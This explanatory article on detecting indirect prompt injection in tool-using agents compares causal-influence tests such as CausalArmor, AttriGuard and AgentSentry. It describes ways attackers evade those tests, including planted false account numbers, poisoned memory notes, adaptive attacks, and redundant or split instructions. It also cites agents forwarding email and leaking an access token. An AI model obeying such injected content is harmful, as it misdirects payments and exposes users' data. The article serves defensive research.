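# Adversarial content that evades causal-influence tests on agent outputs

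## What influence tests are for, and what their opponents know

An influence test estimates whether a piece of text caused a particular output of an AI system, usually by changing the text and observing the output. Security researchers use these tests on AI agents to detect when a web page or an email has taken control of an agent away from its user. An attacker who expects the test can try to write text that steers the agent without the test detecting its influence.

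### Agents, untrusted content and notes

A tool-using agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that the surrounding software runs for it, such as searching the web, sending an email or transferring money. The model reads its context (all the text supplied to it so far) and proposes a tool call. The software executes the call and adds the result to the context. These steps repeat until the model answers without calling a tool.

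Some of the context comes from the operator and the user, who are entitled to direct the agent. The operator, who deploys it, writes the standing instructions and tool descriptions, and the user writes the request. Much of the rest is untrusted content, meaning text that someone other than the user or operator could have written, such as a web page, an email or a tool result. The software can often track which text is untrusted, but the model can't do so reliably because everything reaches it as one stream of text. Current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025).

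Indirect prompt injection exploits that gap. An attacker places instructions or steering in untrusted content so that an agent serves the attacker instead of its user. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu et al., 2026) cites a reported flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an email extract sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. The paper separates attacks that need an extra tool (a request to summarise email ends in a money transfer) from attacks that use only the tools the task already needs but change their inputs. The second kind is generally harder to stop, because taking tools away from the agent doesn't help.

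Many agents also write notes for later use. The documentation for Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a directory of files that the model creates and edits, that persist between sessions, and that the model checks before starting a task. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, count four ways in which something gets into such a store:

- an explicit instruction to remember it
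- a standing policy of saving whatever seems relevant
- an automatic summary when the context fills up or a session ends
- the conversion of a finished task into a reusable procedure

The text itself dictates what the agent stores only when it contains an explicit instruction. In the other cases, the model's own judgment also affects what is stored. Dash and colleagues found no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking where an entry came from, and agents treat what they retrieve as trusted knowledge. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes this as a permission problem, in which a later session inherits a decision about authority that no human made.

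### A note about a supplier

Suppose a user asks an agent in a company's purchasing department for a note on how to pay Marlow Paper, a supplier. The agent reads the company's supplier file, which is trusted because only the accounts staff can edit it, and a web page about Marlow Paper, which is untrusted. It writes a note giving Marlow's bank account as the one ending in 4471. Three weeks later, another session reads the note and pays an invoice.

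An influence test checks whether the web page is the reason the note gives 4471. Whether 4471 is the right account is a separate question, which someone can answer by phoning Marlow. The obvious way to test for influence is a counterfactual run, which means running the agent again on a changed version of what it saw, here without the web page, and comparing the two notes. If the file lists 4471 and the agent copied it from there, the note should stay the same. If the file lists 2093 and the page steered the agent to 4471, the second note should give 2093.

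Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *MemHarmBench*. In one example, an expense record names one company as the recipient of a reimbursement, and an imported note tells the agent to name a different one from now on. The agent stores this as a rule and still names the wrong company in a new session, after the researchers have deleted the note. Across four combinations of agent and model, agents that had retained a rule injected through outside content followed it in 59% to 76% of eligible later sessions. In a little over half, on average, the agent also completed the legitimate task and showed no anomaly in its execution, leaving nothing odd to prompt an investigation. These rates cover only cases where the agent had already stored the rule, and the first task explicitly asked it to adopt a workflow convention, so they are much weaker evidence of how often agents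 store such rules than of how often they follow them.

### Detecting content and testing influence

The more familiar defence is a detector, which uses a classifier or a second language model to check incoming text for injections. An influence test instead estimates how the text affected the agent's output.

A detector and an influence test can disagree in either direction. If the page about Marlow Paper carries a blatant instruction and the agent ignores it, the detector should fire and the influence test should find nothing. If the page instead states a wrong account number in a plain sentence and the number ends up in the note, there is an influence to measure even though the page contains no instruction to detect.

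He and colleagues argue for testing influence because attackers can reword an injection indefinitely, while a detector tuned to known patterns generalises badly to new ones. Their example, an injection written to look like routine company policy, got past PromptArmor, a detector that prompts an ordinary language model to find and remove injected instructions. However an injection is worded, it has to change what the agent does to succeed. That seems right, but it only shows that a successful injection has an effect. It doesn't show that a particular test can measure that effect, and most of the difficulties with influence tests start with this gap.

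An influence test also gives a location. *AttnTrace* (2025) points out that detection can show that a context contains a malicious instruction without showing where it is, which is little use to someone who must decide which of two hundred documents to remove.

Asking the agent where it got the number can't replace an influence test. An agent under an attacker's control can produce a plausible justification for what it did, and an injection can make a model cite the wrong source. Even an honest citation identifies support for the number, which may not be what influenced it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents' records link outputs to evidence, distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from execution that influences it, since a tool result can influence a decision without justifying it. The supplier note could cite the supplier file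 even if its number came from the web page.

### Before the action or after it

Some influence tests act as gates, running after the agent proposes an action and before the software executes it. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate that checks only privileged actions, which are those with high stakes or irreversible effects, such as sending a message or writing a file. Searches and reads go through unchecked. For each privileged action, the system compares the influence of the user's request with that of each untrusted text. If an untrusted text dominates, the system cleans that text and has the agent choose again.

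AttriGuard checks every tool call before allowing it. It queries the agent a second time on a rewritten version of the tool results, which keeps the facts but weakens anything that reads as a command, and it blocks the proposed call if the second run contains no adequate match. He et al. found that this increased the average time per task from 11 to 32 seconds on Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 14 to 41 seconds on Llama 3.3 70B.

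An after-the-fact test runs on a stored record. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches a long context for the texts that contributed most to an output. One of its examples is the Google search summary that recommended glue in pizza sauce, which came from a joke comment on Reddit. On one question-answering dataset, the method found 89% of the texts that the PoisonedRAG attack had planted. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies the idea to whole agent runs by resampling one recorded step and measuring how the distribution of outcomes shifts.

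A gate has to return a result within seconds, with no prior evidence that anything is wrong. An investigator has more time and usually starts from a suspicious output, but depends on the record. If the company kept the note but not the version of the web page that the agent read, the investigator has nothing to replay. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that a label assigned from a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that co-occurs with it, so someone has to rerun the agent with the suspected cause changed.

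The supplier note doesn't fit neatly under either kind of test. CausalArmor would treat saving it as a privileged action because it is a file write. AttriGuard would also check the action if the agent saves the note through a tool, though its scope excludes attacks that succeed through generated text alone. In either case, the harm comes from one wrong number in an otherwise correct note and may be discovered only after the money has gone, when only an after-the-fact test is possible.

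### Two errors and their costs

A test can miss a real influence. If the test is a gate before an action, the software then executes the action and the attacker gets what they wanted. A miss in a later investigation is arguably worse, because it gives false assurance. The investigator concludes that the web page had no influence and keeps the note, so every later session that reads the note picks up the attacker's account number.

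A test can also flag a harmless influence for two different reasons. One is measurement error. The agent would have written 4471 anyway, but language models are somewhat random and the second run came out differently. He et al. blame this kind of variation for a drop of roughly 20% in completed tasks when they ran AttriGuard with Llama 3.3 70B on travel bookings, which can take up to 18 tool calls.

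A test can also measure influence correctly and still reach the wrong verdict. Suppose the supplier file has no account number for Marlow, and the user told the agent to look it up on Marlow's own website. The web page then determines the number the agent uses, as the user intended. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, built 24 matched cases of this kind. In each, the user authorises the same action with the same effect (a transfer to Alice, for instance), and all that changes is whether a required value comes from the user or from a legitimate tool. They scored the cases with a reconstruction of CausalArmor's measure because they had no released code for the part they were auditing. Moving the value to the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases, with either of two scoring models (the models whose probabilities supply the influence score).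 On average, this changed the score more than making the action unauthorised did.

Needless flags reduce the useful work agents do. In the same study, switching on a defence called AgentWatcher cut successful attacks from 16% to 0%, but also cut utility from 60% to 28%. Kim and colleagues call the general problem the "over-defense dilemma". It is worse than those percentages suggest, because most of what an agent reads is harmless. Suppose a company's agents write 10,000 notes, ten of which carry an attacker's influence, and a test flags 5% of the harmless ones. The test will raise about 500 false alarms and at most ten true ones, and whoever handles the alarms will soon stop taking them seriously.

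### What the attacker knows

How often a test misses depends on who is trying to defeat it. He et al. describe two levels of attacker. Both can insert any content into tool call results, but neither can alter the user's request, the operator's instructions or the model.

Their "realistic" attacker knows neither the user's task nor the defence, and cannot observe the agent at work. This attacker puts up a page about Marlow Paper and hopes that some company's purchasing agent reads it. The text has to work across many tasks and systems because the attacker cannot tailor it to a particular one.

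Their "adaptive" attacker knows the task, the agent and the defence, and sees feedback, including what the defence blocked. In the example, the attacker knows that the supplier file lists 2093 and how the test changes the web page, and revises the page after each failure. They consider such an attacker unlikely in practice and use it as a stress test.

Many real attackers probably fall between the two. Anyone can learn how a published defence works. The contents of the trusted texts are harder to learn, but a former employee of Marlow's would know the supplier's true account number without knowing anything about the test.

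A static attack is fixed before the attacker knows the defence, and is typically a template with the attacker's goal filled in. An adaptive attack is adjusted to a particular defence, often by repeated trial with feedback. Researchers measure both by attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves the goal. This rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. In their adaptive evaluation, He and colleagues allowed 200 tries on each of 61 cases and counted a case as lost if any try worked. On Gemini 2.5, the success rate against AttriGuard rose from 0% under static attacks to 6.6% under adaptive ones. The rate against MELON, an earlier defence that also compares two runs, rose from 0% to 82%.

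### AgentDojo

Most of the published numbers come from AgentDojo, a benchmark introduced by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024). It simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank. Each environment has a set of user tasks, such as paying a bill, and a set of injection tasks, such as sending money to the attacker. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment. The original version had 97 user tasks and 629 cases. *SecOPD* (2026) lists 949 cases for version 1.2.1, with all of the added cases in the workspace. Of these, He and colleagues used the 882 within AttriGuard's scope.

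In each case the injected text goes where a third party could plausibly have written, such as the body of an email. Ordinary code then inspects the state of the environment to check whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues chose code instead of having a language model judge the output because an injection strong enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge too. They report the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes under attack, and the attack success rate.

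The design suits influence tests fairly well. The experimenter knows which text carries the injection, and the attacker's goal is usually something the user never asked for, so when that goal is achieved, there is little doubt that the injection caused it.

AgentDojo's weaknesses are also well documented. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that all five benchmarks it reviewed, including AgentDojo, supply only template attacks that are not tailored to the task. Debenedetti and colleagues had warned that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any specific attack, and they intended others to add adaptive attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows a case where the injection overwrites the bill that the user wants paid, so the agent fails the task whatever the defence does. In the version that Debenedetti and colleagues described, each case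 ends when its task ends, so the benchmark did not cover a user who gives the same agent several tasks over time, and it leaves out delays like the three weeks between the Marlow note and the payment.

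## How a test measures influence: removing text and replaying the step

The simplest way to test whether a text influenced an output is to take the text away and see how much less likely the output becomes. The result is the leave-one-out score:

log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

Here Y is the output, C is everything in the model's context when it produced Y, and X is the text under test. P(Y | C) is the probability that the model assigns to Y given C. A score of 0 means that removing X does not change this probability. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.7 means that X roughly doubled it. A negative score means that X lowered it.

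### Scoring the supplier note

This example uses invented probabilities for the version of the Marlow Paper case in which the supplier file lists account 2093 and the web page steered the agent to 4471. When the model reached the account number in the note, it gave 4471 a probability of 0.60. Without the web page, the probability would have been 0.001, since nothing else in the context mentions that account. The page's score is log(0.60/0.001), or 6.4. Without the supplier file, the probability would have been 0.95, because nothing would have contradicted the page, so the file's score is log(0.60/0.95), or about −0.5.

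Now suppose the file lists 4471 and the page gives only Marlow's opening hours. Removing the page might lower the probability from 0.98 to 0.97, for a score of 0.01.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the log-probability of a whole note is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. To compute it, the tester feeds a model the context and the finished note and reads off the token probabilities, without generating any new text. This works as well on an old note as on one the agent is about to save.

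The companies that sell the strongest models typically don't let customers look up the probability of a fixed text. A tester can instead compute the score with a different model, as CausalArmor does, or run the agent again on altered input and check whether it proposes the same action, as AttriGuard and AgentSentry do.

### CausalArmor: comparing the request with each untrusted text

CausalArmor runs when the agent proposes a privileged action and the context contains untrusted text. It treats each tool result as one untrusted text. It makes several copies of the context: the full version, one without the user's request, and one without each untrusted text. A scoring model then computes the log-probability of the proposed action under every copy in a single batch. The difference between the full version's log-probability and each other copy's is the leave-one-out score for the request or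 untrusted text missing from that copy.

CausalArmor divides each score by the number of tokens in the action, so that a given margin means the same for a short tool call as for a long one. It then flags an untrusted text if

score of the text > score of the request − τ

where τ is a margin that the operator sets. At the default of τ = 0, the system flags any text that influenced the action more than the user's request did. A very large positive τ flags every text and a very large negative τ flags none. The division by length matters only when τ isn't zero, because otherwise it shrinks both sides equally.

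Two invented cases show how the comparison works. In one, the agent proposes to save the note with the wrong account number. In the other, the web page contains an instruction that makes the agent propose emailing the company's supplier list to an outside address.

| Proposed action | Log-probability, full context | Without the page | Without the request | Page's score | Request's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
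| Save the note with 4471 (80 tokens) | −30 | −38 | −52 | 8 | 22 |
| Email the supplier list (40 tokens) | −10 | −50 | −11 | 40 | 1 |

The user never asked for the email, so removing the user's request hardly changes how likely the agent is to send it, while removing the page makes sending it almost impossible. Kim and colleagues call this pattern a dominance shift and found it in AgentDojo attacks.

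The note doesn't show the pattern. The user did ask for a note about paying Marlow, so removing the request makes all 80 tokens less likely, while removing the page affects little besides the account number. Per token, the page scores 0.10 and the request 0.275, so CausalArmor would let the note through unless τ exceeded 0.175. Scoring only the account number would reverse the result, because the request barely affects which digits the agent writes. The result therefore depends on how much of the output the tester scores, and CausalArmor scores the whole action.

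When CausalArmor flags a text, another language model rewrites it to remove instructions and keep the relevant facts. This cleaning model also sees the user's request and the definition of the proposed tool, which helps it tell an injection from ordinary data. The system then blanks out all the reasoning the agent wrote after the first flagged text. In one banking example, the agent had already accepted a false claim in a tampered notice, and it still sent the money after the system cleaned the notice. Averaged over all their experiments, Kim and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 0.29% with blanking and 1.75% without it. After the blanking, the agent chooses again, and in the published algorithm the system executes this second choice without another check.

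The default scoring model is Gemma 3 12B, far smaller than the agents it stands in for. To justify the substitution, Kim and colleagues cite earlier work that found a correlation of 0.94 between the leave-one-out scores of models differing tenfold in size. They couldn't repeat that comparison on their own agents, which ran on closed models. Instead, they tested scoring models of different families and sizes with Gemini 3 Pro as the agent and counted how many attacks got through. Models above 8 billion parameters caught most attacks, and those above 12 billion caught nearly all. The slides for their conference talk, *Causal Armor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), still list how well a small model's scores match a large model's as an open question.

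On AgentDojo, CausalArmor reduced the success rate of the benchmark's standard attack from 32.5% to 0.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and from 5.1% to 0.1% with Gemini 3 Pro. The rate stayed below 0.5% on two other attack templates, which a language model wrote based on where the standard one failed. But the defence also lowered the share of tasks that Gemini 3 Pro completed without any attack, from 92.8% to 86.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 showed a similar drop.

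A harder trial used DoomArena, a benchmark in which the attacker is a language model that reads the conversation and can overwrite the product database. The attack success rate fell from 88.9% to 3.7%, while task completion dropped by less than three percentage points. PIGuard, a trained injection detector, reduced attack success to 5.6% but lowered task completion by 18 points.

### What the bound on attack success assumes

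Kim and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the probability that an attack succeeds at some point in a run of T steps:

P(attack succeeds) ≤ T · |Y_mal| · exp(−(β + γ))

|Y_mal| is the number of malicious privileged actions open to the agent. β and γ measure how strongly the agent prefers the action the user wants. β is the smallest gap between the log-probability of that action and that of any malicious one, once the flagged texts are gone from the context. γ is the least that the cleaned versions of those texts add to the gap when they go back in.

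If the gap in the cleaned context is at least β + γ, each malicious action has a probability of at most exp(−(β + γ)). Adding this up over the malicious actions and the steps proves the limit. For a run of ten steps with five malicious actions, β = 6 and γ = 4 limit the probability of a malicious action to about 0.2%. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the formula gives 2.5, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 1.

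The theorem assumes that β and γ are both positive. Both assumptions depend on how language models behave, which an attacker can affect. For example, γ depends on the cleaning model, which has to read the attacker's text to clean it.

β looks safer, because its definition takes untrusted text out of the context. But it takes out only the texts that CausalArmor flagged. If the test misses the attacker's text, that text is still there, and assuming a positive β then amounts to assuming that the agent resists it unaided. The bound is therefore no evidence that the test catches attacks. It limits the damage from the ones it has caught, provided that the cleaning works.

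The evidence for the two assumptions is fairly weak. For β, Kim and colleagues cite the high share of tasks that strong agents complete when nobody attacks them. But β is a minimum over every step and every malicious action, so we can infer little about it from an average. For γ, they show that the scores of injected texts drop sharply after cleaning, but they don't estimate γ for each malicious action.

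The margin τ doesn't appear in the bound either. Raising τ sends more texts to the cleaning model, which may increase γ, but the inequality used to flag texts needn't hold after the system rewrites them. Kim and colleagues call their guarantee conditional and advise against relying on CausalArmor alone.

### AttriGuard: weakening the text and replaying the step

Removing a text takes away its facts along with any steering, so a page that the user asked the agent to consult gets a high score for doing its job. AttriGuard tries to avoid this by weakening the text. He and colleagues define the control effect of the tool results on a proposed call c as

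log p(c) − log p⁰(c)

where p(c) is the probability of the call given what the agent really read, and p⁰(c) is its probability given tool results that still inform the agent but no longer steer it. This is the leave-one-out score with weakening in place of removal.

The weakening has to be the same for every call, because removing only the cues behind a particular call would require already knowing which cues those are, which is what the test is meant to determine.

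AttriGuard doesn't compute the formula, because neither probability is available from a closed model. Instead, it runs the agent once more and checks whether the call reappears. A single rerun is a coarse substitute for a probability. If weakening the text cuts the chance of a call from 0.9 to 0.5, the call still reappears half the time.

To test a proposed action, AttriGuard keeps the agent's earlier messages and tool calls word for word, substitutes the weakened tool results, and has the agent choose only the next action. Suppose the agent has searched the web, opened Marlow's page and read the supplier file, and now proposes to save the note. If the agent started again from the beginning, it might read the file first or search twice, and by the fourth step nobody could tell whether a difference came from the weakened text or from ordinary variation between runs.

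Alternatively, a test can reuse the log up to a given step and let the agent continue from there. *Bridge Evidence* (2026), a study of search agents, does this after deleting one of the ten documents that the agent saw at that step. This captures effects that appear several steps later, which a test of only the next action would miss. Static measures of a document's usefulness did not predict the effects that the study found. The study attributes every later difference to the missing document, which is valid only if the agent would have repeated its original behavior with the document left in, and language models often behave differently when rerun on the same input.

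The right step to replay is hard to find. *Causal Agent Replay* points out that the step that executes a harmful action is usually not the step where the agent decided on it. On one benchmark of failed runs, language models that read the record correctly name the responsible step only about 14% of the time. AttriGuard avoids this problem by testing every tool call as the agent makes it.

**Weakening.** A language model rewrites each new tool result at one of three levels, each of which includes the one before:

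- Level 1 turns structured data, such as labelled fields or anything resembling a function call, into ordinary sentences. Agents issue their own tool calls in similar formats, so these structures can prompt an action.
- Level 2 also turns commands and direct address into third-person description. A sentence telling the reader to send a report becomes a statement that the text mentions sending one. The rewriting instructions also call for deleting any claim that a message comes from someone addressing the assistant.
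- Level 3 also removes reasons that make an action look necessary, such as a claim that one step has to come before another.

**The survival check.** AttriGuard then decides whether the proposed call survived:

1. If the second run contains no call to the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the proposed call.
2. If the second run contains the same call with the same arguments, ignoring differences of formatting, AttriGuard allows it.
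3. If the tool matches but the arguments differ, a judge (a language model) sees the user's request, the proposed call and the alternatives from the second run, and decides whether the call is consistent with the task.

The judge is needed because an agent rarely words the same email the same way twice. When He and colleagues required exact matches instead, attacks still failed, but the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 70.6% to 64.7%. They also had to tell the agent to issue all independent calls together. Otherwise one run might make two calls at once while the other made the second later, and AttriGuard would block a call only because it came early.

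On AgentDojo, AttriGuard reduced the attack success rate to 0% for all four models tested (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B) under four static attacks. Without a defence, attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B succeeded in more than 75% of cases in some settings.

That 0% depends on the strength of the rewriting. The main experiments used level 2. At level 1, 12.17% of attacks succeeded in a trial with GPT-4.1-mini and an attack that poses as the user and names the available tools, probably because turning structured data into sentences leaves the pose intact. Operators still have a reason to choose level 1, because the agent completed more tasks when it was not under attack (76.5%, against 70.6% at level 2). Running the agent on weakened text alone, with no comparison, also stopped every attack but reduced task completion without an attack to 61.8%.

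The results on a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, are much more mixed. Average attack success fell from 52% to 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 44% to 38% with Llama 3.3 70B. He and colleagues explain that this benchmark counts any use of certain sensitive tools as a successful attack, even when the user asked for it. The objection is reasonable, but they don't say how many of the remaining cases it accounts for.

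### AgentSentry and CausalTrace

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varies the user's request as well as the untrusted content. Each time a tool result arrives, the system saves the agent's state and compares up to four dry runs, in which the agent proposes actions but executes none. The runs pair either the real request or a fixed probe with either the original content or a cleaned version. Under the probe, the model judges whether the content is meant to direct the agent and quotes the passages that are. Cleaning deletes those passages. The rest of the saved state, the available tools and the sampling settings stay fixed. The system raises an alarm if cleaning makes the agent drop both its pending action under the real request and the action it proposed under the probe. Two further rules cover influence that builds up over three successive tool results, and injected actions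 that the agent proposes only later.

In one recorded case, a calendar entry carried an instruction to forward the user's email. The probe exposed the instruction at once, but for two steps the agent kept arranging the lunch the user wanted. Cleaning did not change its proposals during those steps. At the third step, the agent proposed reading the unread email. That proposal disappeared in the cleaned run, so AgentSentry raised the alarm, and the agent finished booking the lunch.

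AgentSentry's influence test depends on a detector, because it can only test passages that the model has already quoted as suspicious. If the detection probe finds nothing, the cleaned and original runs are identical. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the probe with weaker versions, attack success on the workspace tasks rose from 0% to 20–21%, nearly as high as the 22.5% they measured with cleaning switched off.

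No attack succeeded against the full system in 949 AgentDojo cases on each of three models, and the system intervened needlessly in 2% to 5% of harmless tasks. Zero successes in 949 cases is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.39%, and that bound applies only to attacks like the three families tested. In longer runs, where injections were delayed, passed through memory or arrived in pieces, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded.

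The same study tested the other two gates and got much worse results than their developers had reported. CausalArmor let through about 12% to 13% of attacks, averaged over the attack families, and intervened in 45% to 66% of harmless tasks. AttriGuard let through 1.5% to 7.3% of attacks and intervened in 21% to 26% of harmless tasks. Different agent models and attacks may explain part of the gap, and researchers seldom tune a competitor's system as carefully as their own. Still, an attack success rate near zero in a defence's first paper is poor evidence of how well the defence will work on another company's agent.

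*Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) describes CausalTrace, which applies the intervention to a model of a recorded run. The system turns the record into a graph whose links show where one step supplied data to another, passed on trust, or made a later step possible. It then uses do-calculus, a set of rules for predicting the effect of an intervention from a causal graph, to estimate whether the harm would have occurred if the injection had been blocked. The test varies the injection while keeping the recorded run and its links fixed. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to add a reaction to an issue on GitLab, a site for managing code, and text hidden in the page leads the agent through several individually ordinary steps to create an access token and send it to an attacker. The method needs few calls to a language model, and it outperformed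 detectors that look only at content. But a missing or mistaken link gives a wrong answer, and there is no second run of the agent to expose the mistake.

### Four assumptions behind the designs

These tests all compare what happened with an altered version, so the altered version has to be a fair reference. CausalArmor scores actions in a context with no user request, which an agent would hardly ever meet in use, and the model's probabilities there may be erratic. AttriGuard depends on a language model to rewrite text faithfully, and He and colleagues found that weaker rewriting models reduced the number of completed tasks and occasionally let an attack through. Its replay also keeps everything the agent wrote earlier, including the kind of reasoning that CausalArmor blanks out. If Marlow's page had already led the agent to write that 4471 was the current account, that sentence would remain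 in the second run beside the weakened page.

CausalArmor also assumes that testing one text at a time is enough. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could spread influence so thinly that no single text stands out. They argue that this is hard in natural language, because an attack usually needs one decisive passage to turn the preparation into an action. They suggest scoring groups of texts, for instance with approximations to Shapley values, which average a text's contribution over many combinations. AttriGuard is less exposed because it weakens all the tool results together, but it then can't identify which one was responsible. AgentSentry needs its rule about successive tool results because influence can be spread across them. One kind of attack makes the agent quietly gather more data than the user asked for. In the longer runs, it succeeded 7 of 48 times with the rule on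 and 43 of 48 times with it off.

The third assumption is that the scoring model behaves like the agent. This matters most for CausalArmor, which gets its scores from a small model that may respond to a page quite differently from the agent. An attacker who knows which scoring model a company uses can also tune a text against it, so Kim and colleagues recommend keeping the model's identity secret or changing the model regularly. AttriGuard and AgentSentry mostly avoid the problem by rerunning the agent's own model. An investigator can do the same only while that version of the model is available.

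Finally, the three gates treat influence from untrusted text as a sign of wrongdoing. He and colleagues state the premise that in legitimate work the user's request mostly determines what the agent does, while outside text mainly supplies facts. Relying on this premise can produce false alarms, as Ahad and colleagues' matched cases showed, but it can also produce misses. AttriGuard's rewriting deliberately preserves names and numbers, so if Marlow's page states in a plain sentence that the account is 4471, the weakened page states it too. An agent that believes the page will propose the same note in both runs, and the note will pass. Zhang and colleagues found misses of this kind when they built attacks specifically against AgentSentry. Of the 19 attacks that worked on an undefended agent, two got past the defence, and both supplied a false recipient as if it were ordinary data.

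## Untrusted text that repeats what trusted sources already say

The leave-one-out score of a text depends on what else is in the context. If two texts give the agent the same account number, removing either one leaves the other, and neither seems to have had any influence. Suppose the supplier file lists 4471, Marlow's web page also gives 4471, and the agent writes that number in its note. With invented probabilities:

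| What the agent read | Probability of 4471 | Score of the missing text |
|---|---|---|
| File and page | 0.98 | |
| File only | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Page only | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Neither | 0.001 | 6.9 (both together) |

The page scores 0.01, the same as when it gave only Marlow's opening hours. The file scores hardly any higher, although it is the source the agent should rely on. Without either text, though, the agent would almost never have written 4471.

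The file and the page are redundant causes, meaning either would have produced the output alone. Joint causes produce the output only together. An attacker can create redundant causes by planting copies and joint causes by splitting an instruction into parts. A test that works on copies can fail badly on split instructions.

### Overdetermination

The philosopher David Lewis analysed a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. Lawyers apply the same idea in the "but-for" test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that, for events that involve chance, Lewis counted an effect as dependent on a cause if the effect would have been much less likely without it. The leave-one-out score measures that difference in likelihood.

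The analysis fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. If two rocks hit a bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to shatter it, the bottle would have broken without the first rock and also without the second. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Lewis set such symmetrical cases aside because he thought people had no clear judgements about them. An investigator can't ignore them, because an attacker can produce them at will.

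*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) compares three versions of a definition that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl. In one example, lightning strikes a dry forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned the forest down. The two older versions count the lightning as a cause because they allow us to imagine that the arsonist never dropped the match, in which case the fire depends on the lightning. They count the match as a cause for the same reason. The 2015 version allows us to hold other facts fixed only as they actually were, so the lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is only part of it. If the fire had needed both, all three versions would have counted each one as a cause by itself.

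To test the supplier note, a tester following the older versions would remove the supplier file first and then score the page, whose removal lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.001. A tester following the 2015 version would remove the file and the page together. The score is about 6.9 either way. It is hard to know which texts to combine, because a context of 200 texts contains 19,900 pairs and far more groups of three or more.

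Neither procedure reveals which text the agent relied on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case in which a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" and the soldiers advance. Soldiers obey the senior officer, so the major's order is the cause, but removing either order alone changes nothing. Lewis's later theory handles this by altering the orders instead of removing them. The soldiers would have acted differently if the major had given a different order, but not if the sergeant had.

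A tester could do the same with the note by changing the number on the page to 5555 and running the agent again. If the new note still gives 4471, the agent ranks the file above the page. If it gives 5555, the page can override the file, which the company would want to know even though today's note is correct. This test extrapolates from the philosophy and is not established for agents. One weakness is that the edit creates a disagreement that the real context didn't contain, and an agent might ask the user which number to trust.

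### Three measures compared

Wang and colleagues, who built TracLLM, illustrate the problem with a question about when the second season of the television series *Andor* comes out. The context contains an injected instruction to answer 22 April 2025 and an ordinary sentence giving the same date. The model answers with that date, and it would still do so if only one of the two texts were removed.

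Another test is to show the model each text alone and check whether the output still appears. Both *Andor* texts pass, but the test fails when the model has to combine texts to reach an answer. In another of their examples, the question is whether Alice or Charlie is taller. One text compares Alice with Bob and another compares Bob with Charlie, so neither answers the question alone.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, covers both situations. Start with an empty context, add the texts one at a time in random order, and credit each text with the change that it makes when it arrives. A text's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

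φ(i) = Σ [ |R|! · (n − |R| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(R with i) − v(R) ]

Here n is the number of texts, and the sum runs over every set R of texts that doesn't include text i. v(R) measures how strongly the model produces the output when it sees only the texts in R. The fraction is the share of orderings of the n texts in which exactly the texts in R come before text i.

For simplicity, let v be 1 if the output appears and 0 if it doesn't. Two redundant texts each get ½ · (1 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 1) = ½, and two joint texts each get ½ · (0 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 0) = ½. With m texts, all the credit goes to the first to arrive if they are redundant and to the last if they are joint. Each text comes first in 1/m of the orders and last in 1/m, so it gets 1/m of the credit in both cases.

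Between these extremes, an output may need some number k of the m texts. For example, an agent might require two sources to agree on an account number and find three that do. Elections work the same way, and Chockler and Halpern use them in *Responsibility and Blame* to introduce a fourth measure. A voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + c), where c is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change for this voter's vote to decide the result. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have to change, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each voter on the winning side has a responsibility of 1.

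For m ≥ 2, each responsible text gets these scores:

| How the texts produce the output | Leave-one-out | Text alone | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the m texts is enough | 0 | 1 | 1/m | 1/m |
| The output needs all m texts | 1 | 0 | 1/m | 1 |
| The output needs k of the m texts (1 < k < m) | 0 | 0 | 1/m | 1/(m − k + 1) |

Leave-one-out testing misses redundant texts because removing any one of them doesn't change the output. Testing each text alone can catch these, but it misses texts that affect the output only in combination. Running both tests doesn't fully solve the problem, since both miss every text when the output needs any k of the m texts, where 1 < k < m.

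The Shapley value never falls to zero for a responsible text, but it shrinks as copies are added. With 20 copies, each scores only 0.05, so a test that flags texts above a fixed score will miss them if the attacker plants enough. The Shapley value is also the same for redundant and joint texts, so an investigator can't tell from it whether removing one text would stop the output, as it would for joint texts but not for redundant ones. The degree of responsibility distinguishes the two cases, but computing it requires searching for the smallest set of changes.

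All these measures also assume that the model wouldn't produce the output unprompted. If the page states a fact that the model learned in training, the model's own knowledge is another redundant cause, and the measures don't attribute the output to any text. Wang and colleagues suggest checking for this by measuring how likely the output is with no context.

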